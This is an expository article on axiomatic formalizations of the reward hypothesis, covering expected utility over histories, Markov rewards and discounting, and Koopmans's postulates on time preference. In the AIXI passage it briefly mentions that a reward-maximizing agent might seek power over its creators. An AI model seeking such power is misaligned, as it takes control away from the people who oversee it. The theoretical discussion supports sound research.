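# Axiomatic formalizations of the reward hypothesis

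## The claim and the concepts needed to state it

The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals that underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the field, say that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total reward. Their examples include rewarding a robot in proportion to its forward motion so that it learns to walk, and subtracting a point for every step it spends in a maze so that it learns to escape. Axiomatic formalizations of the hypothesis try to establish exactly which goals can be expressed as reward. They set conditions on a person's preferences and prove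 that a goal can be translated into reward if and only if it meets those conditions.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal, as Murphy (2025) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. If a goal is one fixed way of behaving, with a single right action in each situation, the hypothesis holds trivially, because a designer can give a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for anything else, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The hypothesis fails if a goal is instead a set of acceptable ways of behaving, with everything outside the set unacceptable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) recounts a proof that no reward of the ordinary kind picks out certain such sets.

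The axiomatic work mostly treats a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes. A ranking carries more information than a choice of the best behaviour, because it also allows any two suboptimal behaviours to be compared. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from such a ranking and ends with a list of requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than a yes or no. Understanding how these requirements are derived requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and decision theory.

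### Agents, histories and returns

The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward. A *state* is a description of the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is a choice available to the agent in that state. A *transition* is one step of experience, such as a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A *history*, which many authors call a trajectory, is a sequence of successive transitions. Histories here are finite unless stated otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, "drive when the road is dry, wait when it is icy" is a policy in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

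A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state and reward that depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this last condition as a restriction on how one describes the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if ice that formed an hour ago is still on the road, the state must include it. Bowling and colleagues drop the condition and let the environment depend on the whole history. Their agent sees only observations, and a transition consists of an observation and an action.

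In a simplified example, a delivery robot's experience consists of three transitions, in which it delivers a parcel, waits, or crashes. A *reward* is a number attached to a transition, and the robot's owner sets it at 5 for deliver, 0 for wait and −20 for crash.

The *return* of a history is the total of its rewards, usually after some shrinking of the later ones. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much they shrink: the first reward counts in full, the next counts γ times its face value, the one after that γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the history wait, deliver, deliver has the return

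0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 0 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55.

If the wait comes at the end instead, the return rises to 5 + 4.5 + 0 = 9.5. Without discounting (γ = 1), both histories have a return of 10, and the owner's rewards would give the robot no reason to hurry. Discounting also keeps the return of an endless history finite. A robot that delivered forever would collect an infinite undiscounted total, but with γ = 0.9 its return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Murphy also interprets γ as the assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step, which for this robot would be one in ten.

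A quicker way to get 8.55 is to work backwards. The last delivery is worth 5, and the final two together are worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Including the wait before them gives the whole history a value of 0 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. At each stage, the value of a history depends only on the reward of its first transition and the value of the remainder. Learning algorithms constantly use this shortcut. The reinforcement learning theorems of 2019 to 2023 are largely about when a ranking of histories permits it, though they also allow the discount to differ from one transition to another.

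The owner's reward is a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest transition. A delivery earns 5 whatever came before it. If she instead gave 5 for an ordinary delivery and 8 for one that directly follows another, the reward would depend on earlier history and would no longer be Markov. She could make it Markov again by adding to the description of each transition whether the previous step was a delivery. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in that description, so the description must be held fixed in any claim about what Markov reward can express.

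### Rankings, lotteries and utilities

All these calculations took the numbers 5, 0 and −20 as given, but a reward of −20 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho ask what a reward of 7 means and answer that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, much as a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. The axiomatic approach therefore starts with preferences and derives the numbers from them.

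The preferences must cover risk because an agent seldom controls exactly which history occurs. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, here usually histories. Sending the robot out on a poor road might be a lottery with a 90% chance of deliver and a 10% chance of crash. Every policy produces a lottery over histories in a given environment, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. A *preference relation* ranks lotteries by specifying, for two lotteries A and B, whether A is at least as good as B, written A ≽ B. The person is *indifferent* between A and B if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, and strictly prefers A if only A ≽ B holds.

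A *utility function* represents a ranking of lotteries by assigning each lottery a number, so that A's number is at least as large as B's exactly when A ≽ B. Under the four expected utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, one can choose the function so that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A reward belongs to a single transition, and a return to a whole history. A utility function need not involve either, but the reward hypothesis amounts to the claim that the utility of a history can always be a return.

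Suppose the robot's owner ranks lotteries over single-step histories by expected reward, with 5 for a delivery, 0 for waiting and −20 for a crash. The drive on the poor road has an expected reward of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5, which is more than the 0 for waiting, so she sends the robot out. Her break-even point is an 80% chance of delivery, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0. Relative to the other two rewards, −20 therefore means that she is indifferent between a sure wait and a drive that ends in a crash one time in five. If the reward for a crash were −50 instead, the order of the three transitions would stay the same, but the expected reward of the drive on the poor road would fall to 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. She would then keep the robot at home, and her break-even point would rise to about 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses a similar reversal to show that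 numbers which record only an order cannot sensibly be averaged. Preferences over lotteries also determine the relative distances between outcomes.

The utilities are still not unique. Multiplying them all by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every comparison between lotteries unchanged. Rewards can be multiplied in this way, but in general a constant can't be added to them, because it is added at every transition and so changes the return of a longer history by more. If 1 is added to each of the robot's rewards, then at a discount of 0.9, waiting nine times in a row has a return of about 6.13 instead of 0, which is more than the return of 6 for delivering one parcel and stopping.

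### What an axiomatic result establishes

In decision theory, an axiom is a condition that a ranking may or may not meet, and it need not be self-evident. An axiomatization, or *representation theorem*, is an equivalence. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe it as a theorem that links a decision rule stated in theoretical terms, such as maximizing utility, to conditions on something observable in principle, such as a person's choices between pairs of options. The theorem usually has a second part, on uniqueness, which states how much the utilities or other numbers in the rule can change while still representing the same choices.

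The simplest theorem of this kind does not involve lotteries. It says that a ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function that represents it if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose a ranking is complete and transitive, and let each option's score be the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better than B, then A's score is higher, because only A's count includes A. By completeness, every pair falls under one of these cases, so the scores are a utility function. Conversely, if a utility function exists, the ranking must be complete and transitive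 because it mirrors the order of the numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. A buyer might rank car B above car A for speed, C above B for safety, and A above C for looks. A utility function for her would have to assign B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which is impossible.

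The result would be much less informative without the "only if". Suppose a theorem said only that a suitable reward exists for any owner who cares about nothing except the number of deliveries. That is true, since a reward of 1 per delivery without discounting works, but it leaves open the case of an owner who also minds crashes. She fails the condition but may still have a suitable reward, as the robot's three rewards show. When the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, no reward of the given form can express a goal that fails any one of them.

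Here is how such an exclusion works for the robot. Suppose the owner wants deliveries spaced out. Taken as single steps, she prefers deliver to wait. Straight after a delivery, though, she prefers a wait to another delivery, so she ranks the history deliver, wait above deliver, deliver. Try to find a Markov reward r and a constant discount γ whose returns match this ranking. The preference over single steps requires r(deliver) > r(wait). The preference over two-step histories requires

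r(deliver) + γ r(wait) > r(deliver) + γ r(deliver).

The first term is the same on both sides and cancels. If γ is positive, this leaves r(wait) > r(deliver), which contradicts the requirement from single steps. If γ is 0, the two histories tie, which is also wrong. So no numbers work unless the designer changes what a transition records.

Whether a reward can express a goal depends as much on the form of the reward as on the goal. If an owner wants her parcels delivered early, an undiscounted sum can't express that preference, because it gives "deliver, deliver, wait" and "wait, deliver, deliver" the same total of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first sequence totals 9.5 and the second 8.55. Richer forms of reward exclude fewer goals, which is why the theorems differ in their axioms even when they address much the same question.

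Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that proving a theory equivalent to a set of axioms does not make it any truer, since choices that contradict utility maximization contradict the axioms to the same extent. They value axioms chiefly as a means of honest persuasion. People who balk at measuring everything they value by one number may find completeness and transitivity acceptable, and the theorem then shows that they have accepted the number as well. By the same argument, someone who is sure that no reward of a given form can express her goal must be able to name an axiom that the goal violates.

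Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that depends on the transition, represents a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies five axioms. Four are the expected utility axioms. The fifth fixes how the strength of a preference between two lotteries changes when the same transition comes before both.

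## Expected utility applied to whole histories

The four expected utility axioms come from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their proof that the axioms yield a utility function appeared in the second edition, in 1947. They left the independence axiom implicit, which confused early readers. They also applied preferences to entire plays of a game, so applying them to an agent's entire histories is a small extension.

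### The four axioms

Let A, B and C be lotteries over histories, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling and colleagues state the following axioms for histories, the first two of which are the same as for a ranking of a finite set of options.

*Completeness* requires that, for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The robot's owner can compare a sure "wait, deliver" with a drive that has a 95% chance of "deliver, deliver" and a 5% chance of a crash. She may be indifferent between them, but having no view would violate the axiom.

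*Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if she ranks "deliver, wait" at least as high as "wait, deliver", and "wait, deliver" at least as high as "wait, wait", then she ranks "deliver, wait" at least as high as "wait, wait".

*Independence* requires that, for all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If she prefers "deliver, wait" to "wait, deliver", she still prefers it when there is a 50% chance that snow will keep the robot waiting whichever she chooses.

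*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then she is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. One such p is the owner's break-even chance of 80%, at which a risky drive is as good as a sure wait.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by supposing that the random outcome is already settled but nobody has seen it. If it has snowed, the owner's choice makes no difference. If it hasn't, she is best off having chosen the history she prefers. Some goals nevertheless violate independence, and others violate continuity or completeness.

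The theorem is that a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if one can assign each history h a utility u(h) so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), where u(A) is the average utility of A. It is easy to show that ranking by average utility satisfies the axioms. Comparisons between averages are complete and transitive. Mixing in C multiplies both averages by p and adds (1 − p)u(C) to each, so it can't reverse a comparison. If B ranks between A and C, then as p goes from 0 to 1, the average for the mixture of A and C moves continuously from u(C) to u(A), so it equals u(B) for some p.

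### Building the utility function

The proof of the other direction derives the utilities from preferences. The owner who wants her deliveries spaced out can serve as an example. No Markov reward with a constant discount can express her goal. To keep the example small, suppose she ranks only seven histories, including the empty one, in which the robot never starts.

For her, the best history is a single delivery (tied with "deliver, wait") and the worst is a crash. We first give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the best and worst were equally good, she would be indifferent between all histories, and every utility could be 0.

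Each of the other histories has a break-even probability, at which she is indifferent between that history for certain and a lottery that gives the best history with that probability and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that this probability exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one. For example, a lottery with a 90% chance of the best history differs from one with an 80% chance only in 10% of the probability, which goes to the best history in the first lottery and to the worst in the second. By independence she strictly prefers the first, so she can't be indifferent between the same history and both lotteries.

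The break-even probability is the history's utility. Here are her answers:

| History | Utility (break-even probability) | Rescaled utility |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | 1 | 5 |
| deliver, wait | 1 | 5 |
| wait, deliver | 0.98 | 4.5 |
| deliver, deliver | 0.92 | 3 |
| empty history | 0.80 | 0 |
| wait | 0.80 | 0 |
| crash | 0 | −20 |

The last column multiplies each utility by 25 and subtracts 20, so that the empty history has a utility of 0.

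Suppose a lottery gives "wait, deliver" and "deliver, deliver" with equal probability. By independence, the owner can replace each history with the best-or-worst lottery that she finds equally good. Her overall chance of the best history is then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.95, the average of the two utilities. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best history, and she prefers a higher chance, so she ranks all lotteries by their average utility.

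An infinite set of histories may have no best member, since one more delivery could always improve a history. Any two histories of unequal value can then serve as reference points, with utility 1 for the better and 0 for the worse. A third history that is better than both has utility 1/p, where p is the probability that makes a lottery between this history and the worse reference point exactly as good as the better reference point. The lottery gives the third history with probability p and the worse reference point otherwise.

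The theorem has also been proved in proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a proof. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2021), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used Isabelle. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean 4, for finite sets of outcomes and by the construction above. A proof assistant confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, but people still have to check that the axioms are the intended ones. In Li's version, the continuity axiom is too strong. Whenever A ≽ B ≽ C and A is strictly better than C, it requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than B and another to be strictly worse. If B is A itself, some mixture of A with the worse lottery C must be strictly better than A, which independence rules out. The printed axioms therefore hold only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. The axiom can be fixed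 by applying it only when B lies strictly between A and C, as Pitis (2019) does in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Li's argument then works once ties are treated separately.

### How far the utilities are unique

The rescaled column in the table represents the owner's preferences just as well as the original does. The second half of the theorem is that if u and v both represent the same ranking of lotteries by their averages, then v is a rescaling of u of this kind, with v(h) = a + b·u(h) for some constant a and some positive constant b. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

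The proof uses the break-even probabilities again. Suppose a history h has the break-even probability c. Then

u(h) = c·u(best) + (1 − c)·u(worst),
v(h) = c·v(best) + (1 − c)·v(worst).

The number c is the same in both lines because it describes the owner's preferences and doesn't depend on the scale. Solving the first line for c and substituting it into the second gives v(h) = a + b·u(h), with

b = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

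In the table, b is 25 and a is −20.

If two utility functions over histories rank every lottery the same way, one must equal a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Later proofs depend on this uniqueness. The proof of the 2022 memorylessness theorem uses it to derive the affine recursion u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where, for each fixed t, r(t) is the constant and γ(t) is the positive multiple. Setting the utility of the empty history to 0 fixes the additive constant in u, so rewards are unique only up to a positive multiple.

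### A reward for every ranking

With these utilities, Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" if rewards may depend on the whole past. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, and define the reward of t after h as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

In the sum of these rewards along a history, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history. The empty history has utility 0, so the undiscounted sum of the rewards equals the utility of the full history.

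The owner's goal in the example, which no Markov reward could express, now has a reward. A delivery earns 5 if it is the first transition, 4.5 if it follows a wait, and 3 − 5 = −2 if it follows another delivery. The history "deliver, deliver" then has a total reward of 5 − 2 = 3, which matches the table.

The same recipe works for any ranking that satisfies the four axioms, which makes the result nearly empty. The axioms exclude some goals, but requiring utility to be a *sum* of rewards excludes no others. The axioms also don't depend on what a history consists of. They apply equally well to apples and bananas, or to non-random plans, as in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026). Two histories that differ only in their first step can therefore have unrelated utilities.

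An agent whose reward depends on its whole history may have to remember everything that has happened to it. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to compute it. The agent would also learn little from experience, since the reward for a delivery after one history implies nothing about the reward for a delivery after another. Pitis argues that learning would be impossible without strong assumptions about how preferences are structured. Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of reward concerns the computation it makes possible rather than the goals it can express.

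Storing a utility for every history can take far more numbers than storing a Markov reward. With 10 possible transitions, there are 10^20 histories of 20 steps, and each may need its own utility. Asking the owner for one break-even probability per second would take about three trillion years. A Markov reward needs 10 rewards and one discount factor if the discount is constant, or 20 numbers in total if the discount varies by transition.

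The figure of 10^20 is a worst case. A utility that depends on the past can still have a short description. For example, the owner who wants her deliveries spaced out may care only about the previous step. But the four axioms don't guarantee that a short description exists. Some researchers still want this generality. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences over full histories to compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one.

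### Infinite histories

Bowling and colleagues state the theorem for a countable set of histories, one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for lotteries with finite support, in which only finitely many histories have positive probability. The set of finite histories built from countably many transitions is countable. Pitis uses a version of the theorem from a 1988 textbook by the economist David Kreps that has no countability condition, so the restriction that matters is finite support. The construction requires finite support because exchanging histories one at a time for best-or-worst lotteries ends only if there are finitely many to exchange.

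A robot with three transitions and a fixed number of steps always produces a lottery with finite support. But if it runs forever and has an even chance of delivering or waiting at each step, every particular history has probability zero. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose adding the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. Under this principle, if a lottery is certain to produce a history at least as good as M, then the lottery is at least as good as M, and the same holds with "at most as good" in both places.

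This needs its own axiom because it doesn't follow from the other four, even though it sounds obvious. Suppose an owner scores each policy by the average utility of its histories, minus 100 times the combined probability of all histories that individually have probability zero. Her ranking satisfies the other four axioms, but she ranks the endlessly random robot below one that waits forever, even if she considers every history the random robot could produce exactly as good as waiting forever. Bowling and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing policies over longer and longer finite histories.

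*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) assigns utilities directly to infinite histories. It generalizes AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, updates its beliefs as it observes, and maximizes expected total reward (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Wyeth and Hutter replace total reward with a general utility function of the history. They do this partly for safety, because an agent that maximizes a reward signal might seek power over its creators no matter what rewards they chose to give it.

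They do require the utility function to be continuous, in a sense unrelated to the continuity axiom: two histories must have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. This guarantees that an optimal policy exists. They give an example where the condition fails and no policy is optimal. An agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to delay by another step, but delaying forever earns 0.

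Finite histories still need utilities in this setting because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history only up to a certain point. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies there. Defining utility as a sum of rewards then fixes the value of dying, because the agent keeps the rewards it has received and gets 0 from then on. If all its rewards are negative, it does better to die early. With a general utility function, the designer can choose the utility of each shortened history.

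Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They explore a rule that evaluates each policy by the worst way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations. For the usual discounted sum of rewards, this gives the same value as the death interpretation if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then has zero reward at every step.

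## Koopmans's axioms for preferences over time, 1960 to 1972

The expected utility axioms allow histories that differ only in their first step to have unrelated utilities. Conditions that relate these utilities come from economics, where Tjalling Koopmans used them to study impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. Earlier economists had treated impatience as a psychological trait, which Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk attributed to people's limited ability to imagine their future wants. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all such motives into a single discount rate, though he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*.

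Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked which conditions on a ranking of infinite consumption streams imply impatience. A stream x = (x1, x2, x3, ...) lists what a person or a society consumes in each period, with no uncertainty. The strategy resembles that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out, but Koopmans started from a ranking of streams instead of lotteries and derived a utility for each period. Below, (a, x) is the stream that begins with consumption a and continues with x, delayed by one period.

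### The five postulates

Koopmans placed five conditions, which he called postulates, on a utility function U that represents the ranking of streams.

*Continuity* requires that small changes to a stream make only small changes to its utility. If M′ < U(x) < M″, there must be a distance d such that M′ < U(y) < M″ for every stream y within d of x. Two streams are close if they differ only slightly in every period.

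*Sensitivity* requires that U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some a, b and x, so the first period must matter at least sometimes. It excludes ranking streams by their long-run average consumption, because changing consumption in one period out of infinitely many doesn't change that average.

*Limited independence* has two halves, each holding for all a, b, x and y:

if U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y);
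if U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y).

Koopmans assumes that the ranking of first periods doesn't depend on what follows, and that the ranking of continuations doesn't depend on what came first. An owner who wants her robot's deliveries spaced out violates the first condition. She prefers a delivery today if the robot will wait tomorrow, but prefers that it wait today if it will deliver tomorrow.

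*Stationarity* requires that U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y). If two streams have the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change how they rank. Someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must therefore prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days, if all other consumption is the same. She makes both comparisons today, so stationarity alone implies nothing about what she will want in a month. But if in every period she applies the same ranking to the streams that start then, she will never want to abandon a plan just because time has passed.

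The fifth postulate, *boundedness*, requires a best and a worst stream, with utilities that no other stream goes above or below.

### From the postulates to a recursion

These conditions are enough to compute the utility of a stream backwards, much as one computes the return of a history from its last reward. Becker and Boyd (2002) give a short proof in their survey, *Recursive Utility*.

We can define the utility of a single period as u(a) = U(a, z), where z is any fixed reference stream. If u(a) = u(b), then a and b are equally good when z follows. The first half of limited independence implies that they are then equally good whatever follows. The first period therefore affects U only through u(a).

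Now suppose that two continuations x and y have the same utility. By stationarity, (a, x) and (a, y) also have the same utility, for every a. The continuation therefore affects the total only through the number U(x). Putting the two steps together gives

U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = W(u(x1), U(x2, x3, ...)),

where W is a function that economists call the *aggregator*. It combines the utility of the present period with the utility of everything after it. The same W applies in every period because the same U evaluates every continuation.

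Limited independence also ensures that W never falls when u rises, and stationarity ensures that W rises strictly with U. Continuity of U makes W continuous. Sensitivity rules out cases where the formula is uninformative, such as ranking streams by long-run average. That ranking gives W(u, U) = U, which ignores the present and holds for many different rankings. This step does not use the best and worst streams.

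The recursion is weaker than the postulates. A person who judges a stream by its worst period satisfies the recursion with the aggregator W = min(u, U), but she violates stationarity. If she starves in the first period, she is indifferent between all continuations, even those she would otherwise rank far apart.

### A recursive utility without a constant discount

The return of a history with a constant discount has the aggregator W = u + βU, where β plays the role that γ plays in reinforcement learning. The postulates also allow the multiplier to depend on the current period, as in W = u + β(u)U. Suppose that there are only two levels of consumption, lean and rich, with

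U(lean, x) = 0 + 0.8 U(x),
U(rich, x) = 10 + 0.5 U(x).

A stream of only lean periods has a utility of 0, and a stream of only rich periods has a utility of 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Every other stream falls in between. Stationarity holds because both multipliers, 0.8 and 0.5, are positive. Limited independence holds because 10 + 0.5U exceeds 0.8U for every U from 0 to 20, so a rich first period is better than a lean one whatever follows.

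Compare two ways of spending the first three periods, each followed either by lean periods forever or by rich periods forever:

| First three periods | Then lean forever | Then rich forever |
|---|---|---|
| rich, lean, lean | 10 | 16.4 |
| lean, rich, rich | 12 | 16 |

The person prefers "lean, rich, rich" if the distant future is lean and "rich, lean, lean" if it is rich. No discounted sum with a constant β can reproduce this reversal, whatever the utilities of the two levels, because everything from the fourth period onwards adds the same amount to both plans. For this person, the future has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 after "rich, lean, lean" but only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 after "lean, rich, rich", so they prefer "rich, lean, lean" if the future is good enough.

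The multipliers for lean forever and rich forever stay at 0.8 and 0.5 if U is replaced by any smooth function f(U) with positive slope, which represents the same ranking of streams. The replacement scales each multiplier by the ratio of f's slope at today's utility to its slope at tomorrow's. On a constant stream the two utilities are equal, so the ratio is 1. Koopmans pointed out in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a Vatican conference volume, that this scale-free discount factor may rise or fall with the level of consumption.

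Economists have practical reasons to want this freedom. Becker and Boyd explain that if every household in a model has its own constant discount factor, the most patient household eventually owns all the capital, and the others spend their wages paying their debts. Aggregators with a variable discount can avoid this result. The economist Larry Epstein proposed one, W = (v(c) + U)e^(−u(c)), where c is consumption and v and u are functions of it. It has the same form as the example, since multiplying it out gives a term for the present plus e^(−u(c)) times the utility of the future.

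### Why some impatience follows

The five postulates do not include a preference for earlier consumption, but together they imply one for many streams. Koopmans called a person impatient with respect to periods a and b, where u(a) > u(b), and a continuation x if she would rather have the better period first, that is, if U(a, b, x) > U(b, a, x).

A simple case shows where this comes from. Let a be a good day and b a bad one, and consider the stream (b, a, a, a, ...), with one bad day at the start and good days forever after. It is worse than having good days forever. Koopmans proved that if one puts more and more good days in front of any stream, its utility approaches that of good days forever. The first good day put in front must therefore raise the utility. If it didn't, stationarity would prevent the second from raising it, and the third, so the utility could never climb to its limit.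 It follows that

U(a, b, a, a, ...) > U(b, a, a, a, ...).

These streams differ only in the order of their first two days, and the person prefers the one in which the bad day comes later. By a similar argument, the person prefers a single good day in a life of bad ones to come early.

The proof doesn't extend to every continuation. Koopmans showed that impatience must hold within certain ranges of values for u(a), u(b) and the utility of the continuation, which he called zones of impatience. According to Becker and Boyd, he was surprised to find any, because economists since Böhm-Bawerk had presumed that impatience was a fact about people's psychology. The result depends on the infinite horizon. Over a fixed, finite number of periods, a person can add up their utilities and ignore the order, but over infinite streams, even weaker conditions than Koopmans's prevent a person from treating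 all periods equally.

Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson (1964), in *Stationary utility and time perspective*, investigated a related property. They proved that one can always choose a scale U* for utility on which the gap between two streams never grows when both are delayed behind the same first period:

|U*(a, x) − U*(a, y)| ≤ |U*(x) − U*(y)|.

They called this time perspective, by analogy with how distant objects look closer together. In the lean-and-rich example, the original scale already has this property, since a lean period shrinks every gap to 80% of its size and a rich period shrinks it to 50%.

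Unlike impatience, time perspective depends on the utility scale. Suppose the streams "rich, then lean forever" and "rich forever" have utilities of 10 and 20, and putting a lean period in front of both changes these to 8 and 16. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8. The scale −1/U ranks all streams with positive utility in the same order, but on it the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.0625. Time perspective therefore means only that a convenient utility scale exists, and doesn't further restrict what a person may prefer.

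### What forces a single discount factor

To derive the sum of β^(t−1)u(x_t) from the recursion, Koopmans needed a stronger independence condition, which he analysed fully in a 1972 chapter. The condition applies limited independence to the first two periods together, so that if U(a, b, x) ≥ U(c, d, x), then U(a, b, y) ≥ U(c, d, y). Trade-offs between the first two periods can't depend on what happens from the third period onwards. The reversal in the lean-and-rich example is a violation of the same kind, but it takes three periods to appear because the example has only two levels of consumption. When levels vary continuously, as the theorem assumes, a violation must already appear in two periods.

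Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simplified proof. Stationarity extends the condition from periods 1 and 2 to periods 2 and 3, then to periods 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, and by a theorem that William Gorman published in 1968, preferences with this pattern of independence have an additive utility:

V1(x1) + V2(x2) + V3(x3) + ...

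At this point, each period could still have its own unrelated function. Now put the same first period in front of every stream. All consumption moves back by one period, so apart from a constant the utility becomes

V2(x1) + V3(x2) + V4(x3) + ...

By stationarity, the ranking hasn't changed. Two additive utilities for the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiple, the same for all periods, and by added constants. Setting every function to 0 at the same consumption level therefore gives V2 = βV1, V3 = βV2 and so on, so V_t = β^(t−1)u, where u is V1.

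It remains to show that β is less than 1. Let R(a) be the value of consuming a forever. Since this stream consists of a followed by itself, R(a) = u(a) + βR(a). If β were 1, u(a) would have to be 0 for every a, which contradicts sensitivity. If β were greater than 1, R(a) = u(a)/(1 − β) would have a negative denominator, so a better level of consumption would be worse to have forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days, but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. They exclude this case by assuming *tail robustness*, which requires that a stream better than some constant stream remain better when that constant level replaces everything after a sufficiently late period, and likewise for "worse".

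The theorem determines β uniquely, and u up to a positive multiple and an added constant. The constant doesn't change the ranking of streams, because all streams are infinite and adding 1 to u raises the utility of each by 1/(1 − β). The robot's histories differ in length, so adding a constant to u could change their ranking.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the original analysis. Koopmans had suggested that his results might extend to unbounded consumption if he dropped the postulate of a best and a worst stream, but his other conditions still force u to be bounded. If u had no upper limit, some streams would grow so fast that their discounted sums were infinite, and these would all have to rank above the streams with finite sums. No stream with a finite sum would be the best of its group, since one could always improve its first period, and no stream with an infinite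 sum would be the worst of its group, since one could always cut a single period's consumption slightly. The values of U would then split into a lower part with no largest number and an upper part with no smallest, which is impossible if they fill an interval, as Koopmans assumed.

The 2008 version avoids this by ranking only streams with a finite discounted value. To do so without mentioning β or u in the axioms, it requires tail robustness and that each stream be exactly as good as some constant one. It also requires a complete and transitive ranking, sensitivity, a simple form of continuity, stationarity and the independence of the first two periods. Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for constant discounting. People's actual choices challenge stationarity more seriously than the other conditions, and its failures led to models such as hyperbolic discounting.

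### The objection from variety

Koopmans did not present the discounted sum as a description of how people think or a standard for how they should. Frederick and colleagues write that his axioms nevertheless helped cement its popularity among economists. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), Koopmans argued that one shouldn't settle the question of discounting entirely in advance, because most decision makers will first want to know what a given objective would make them do.

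The independence conditions are hard to defend for consumption. Frederick and colleagues describe a diner choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Under independence, her choice tonight can't depend on whether she ate Italian food last night or expects to eat it tomorrow. Samuelson had made a similar point in 1952 about wine and milk. Koopmans conceded in 1960 that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism" for independence, since goods can complement each other across periods as well as within them.

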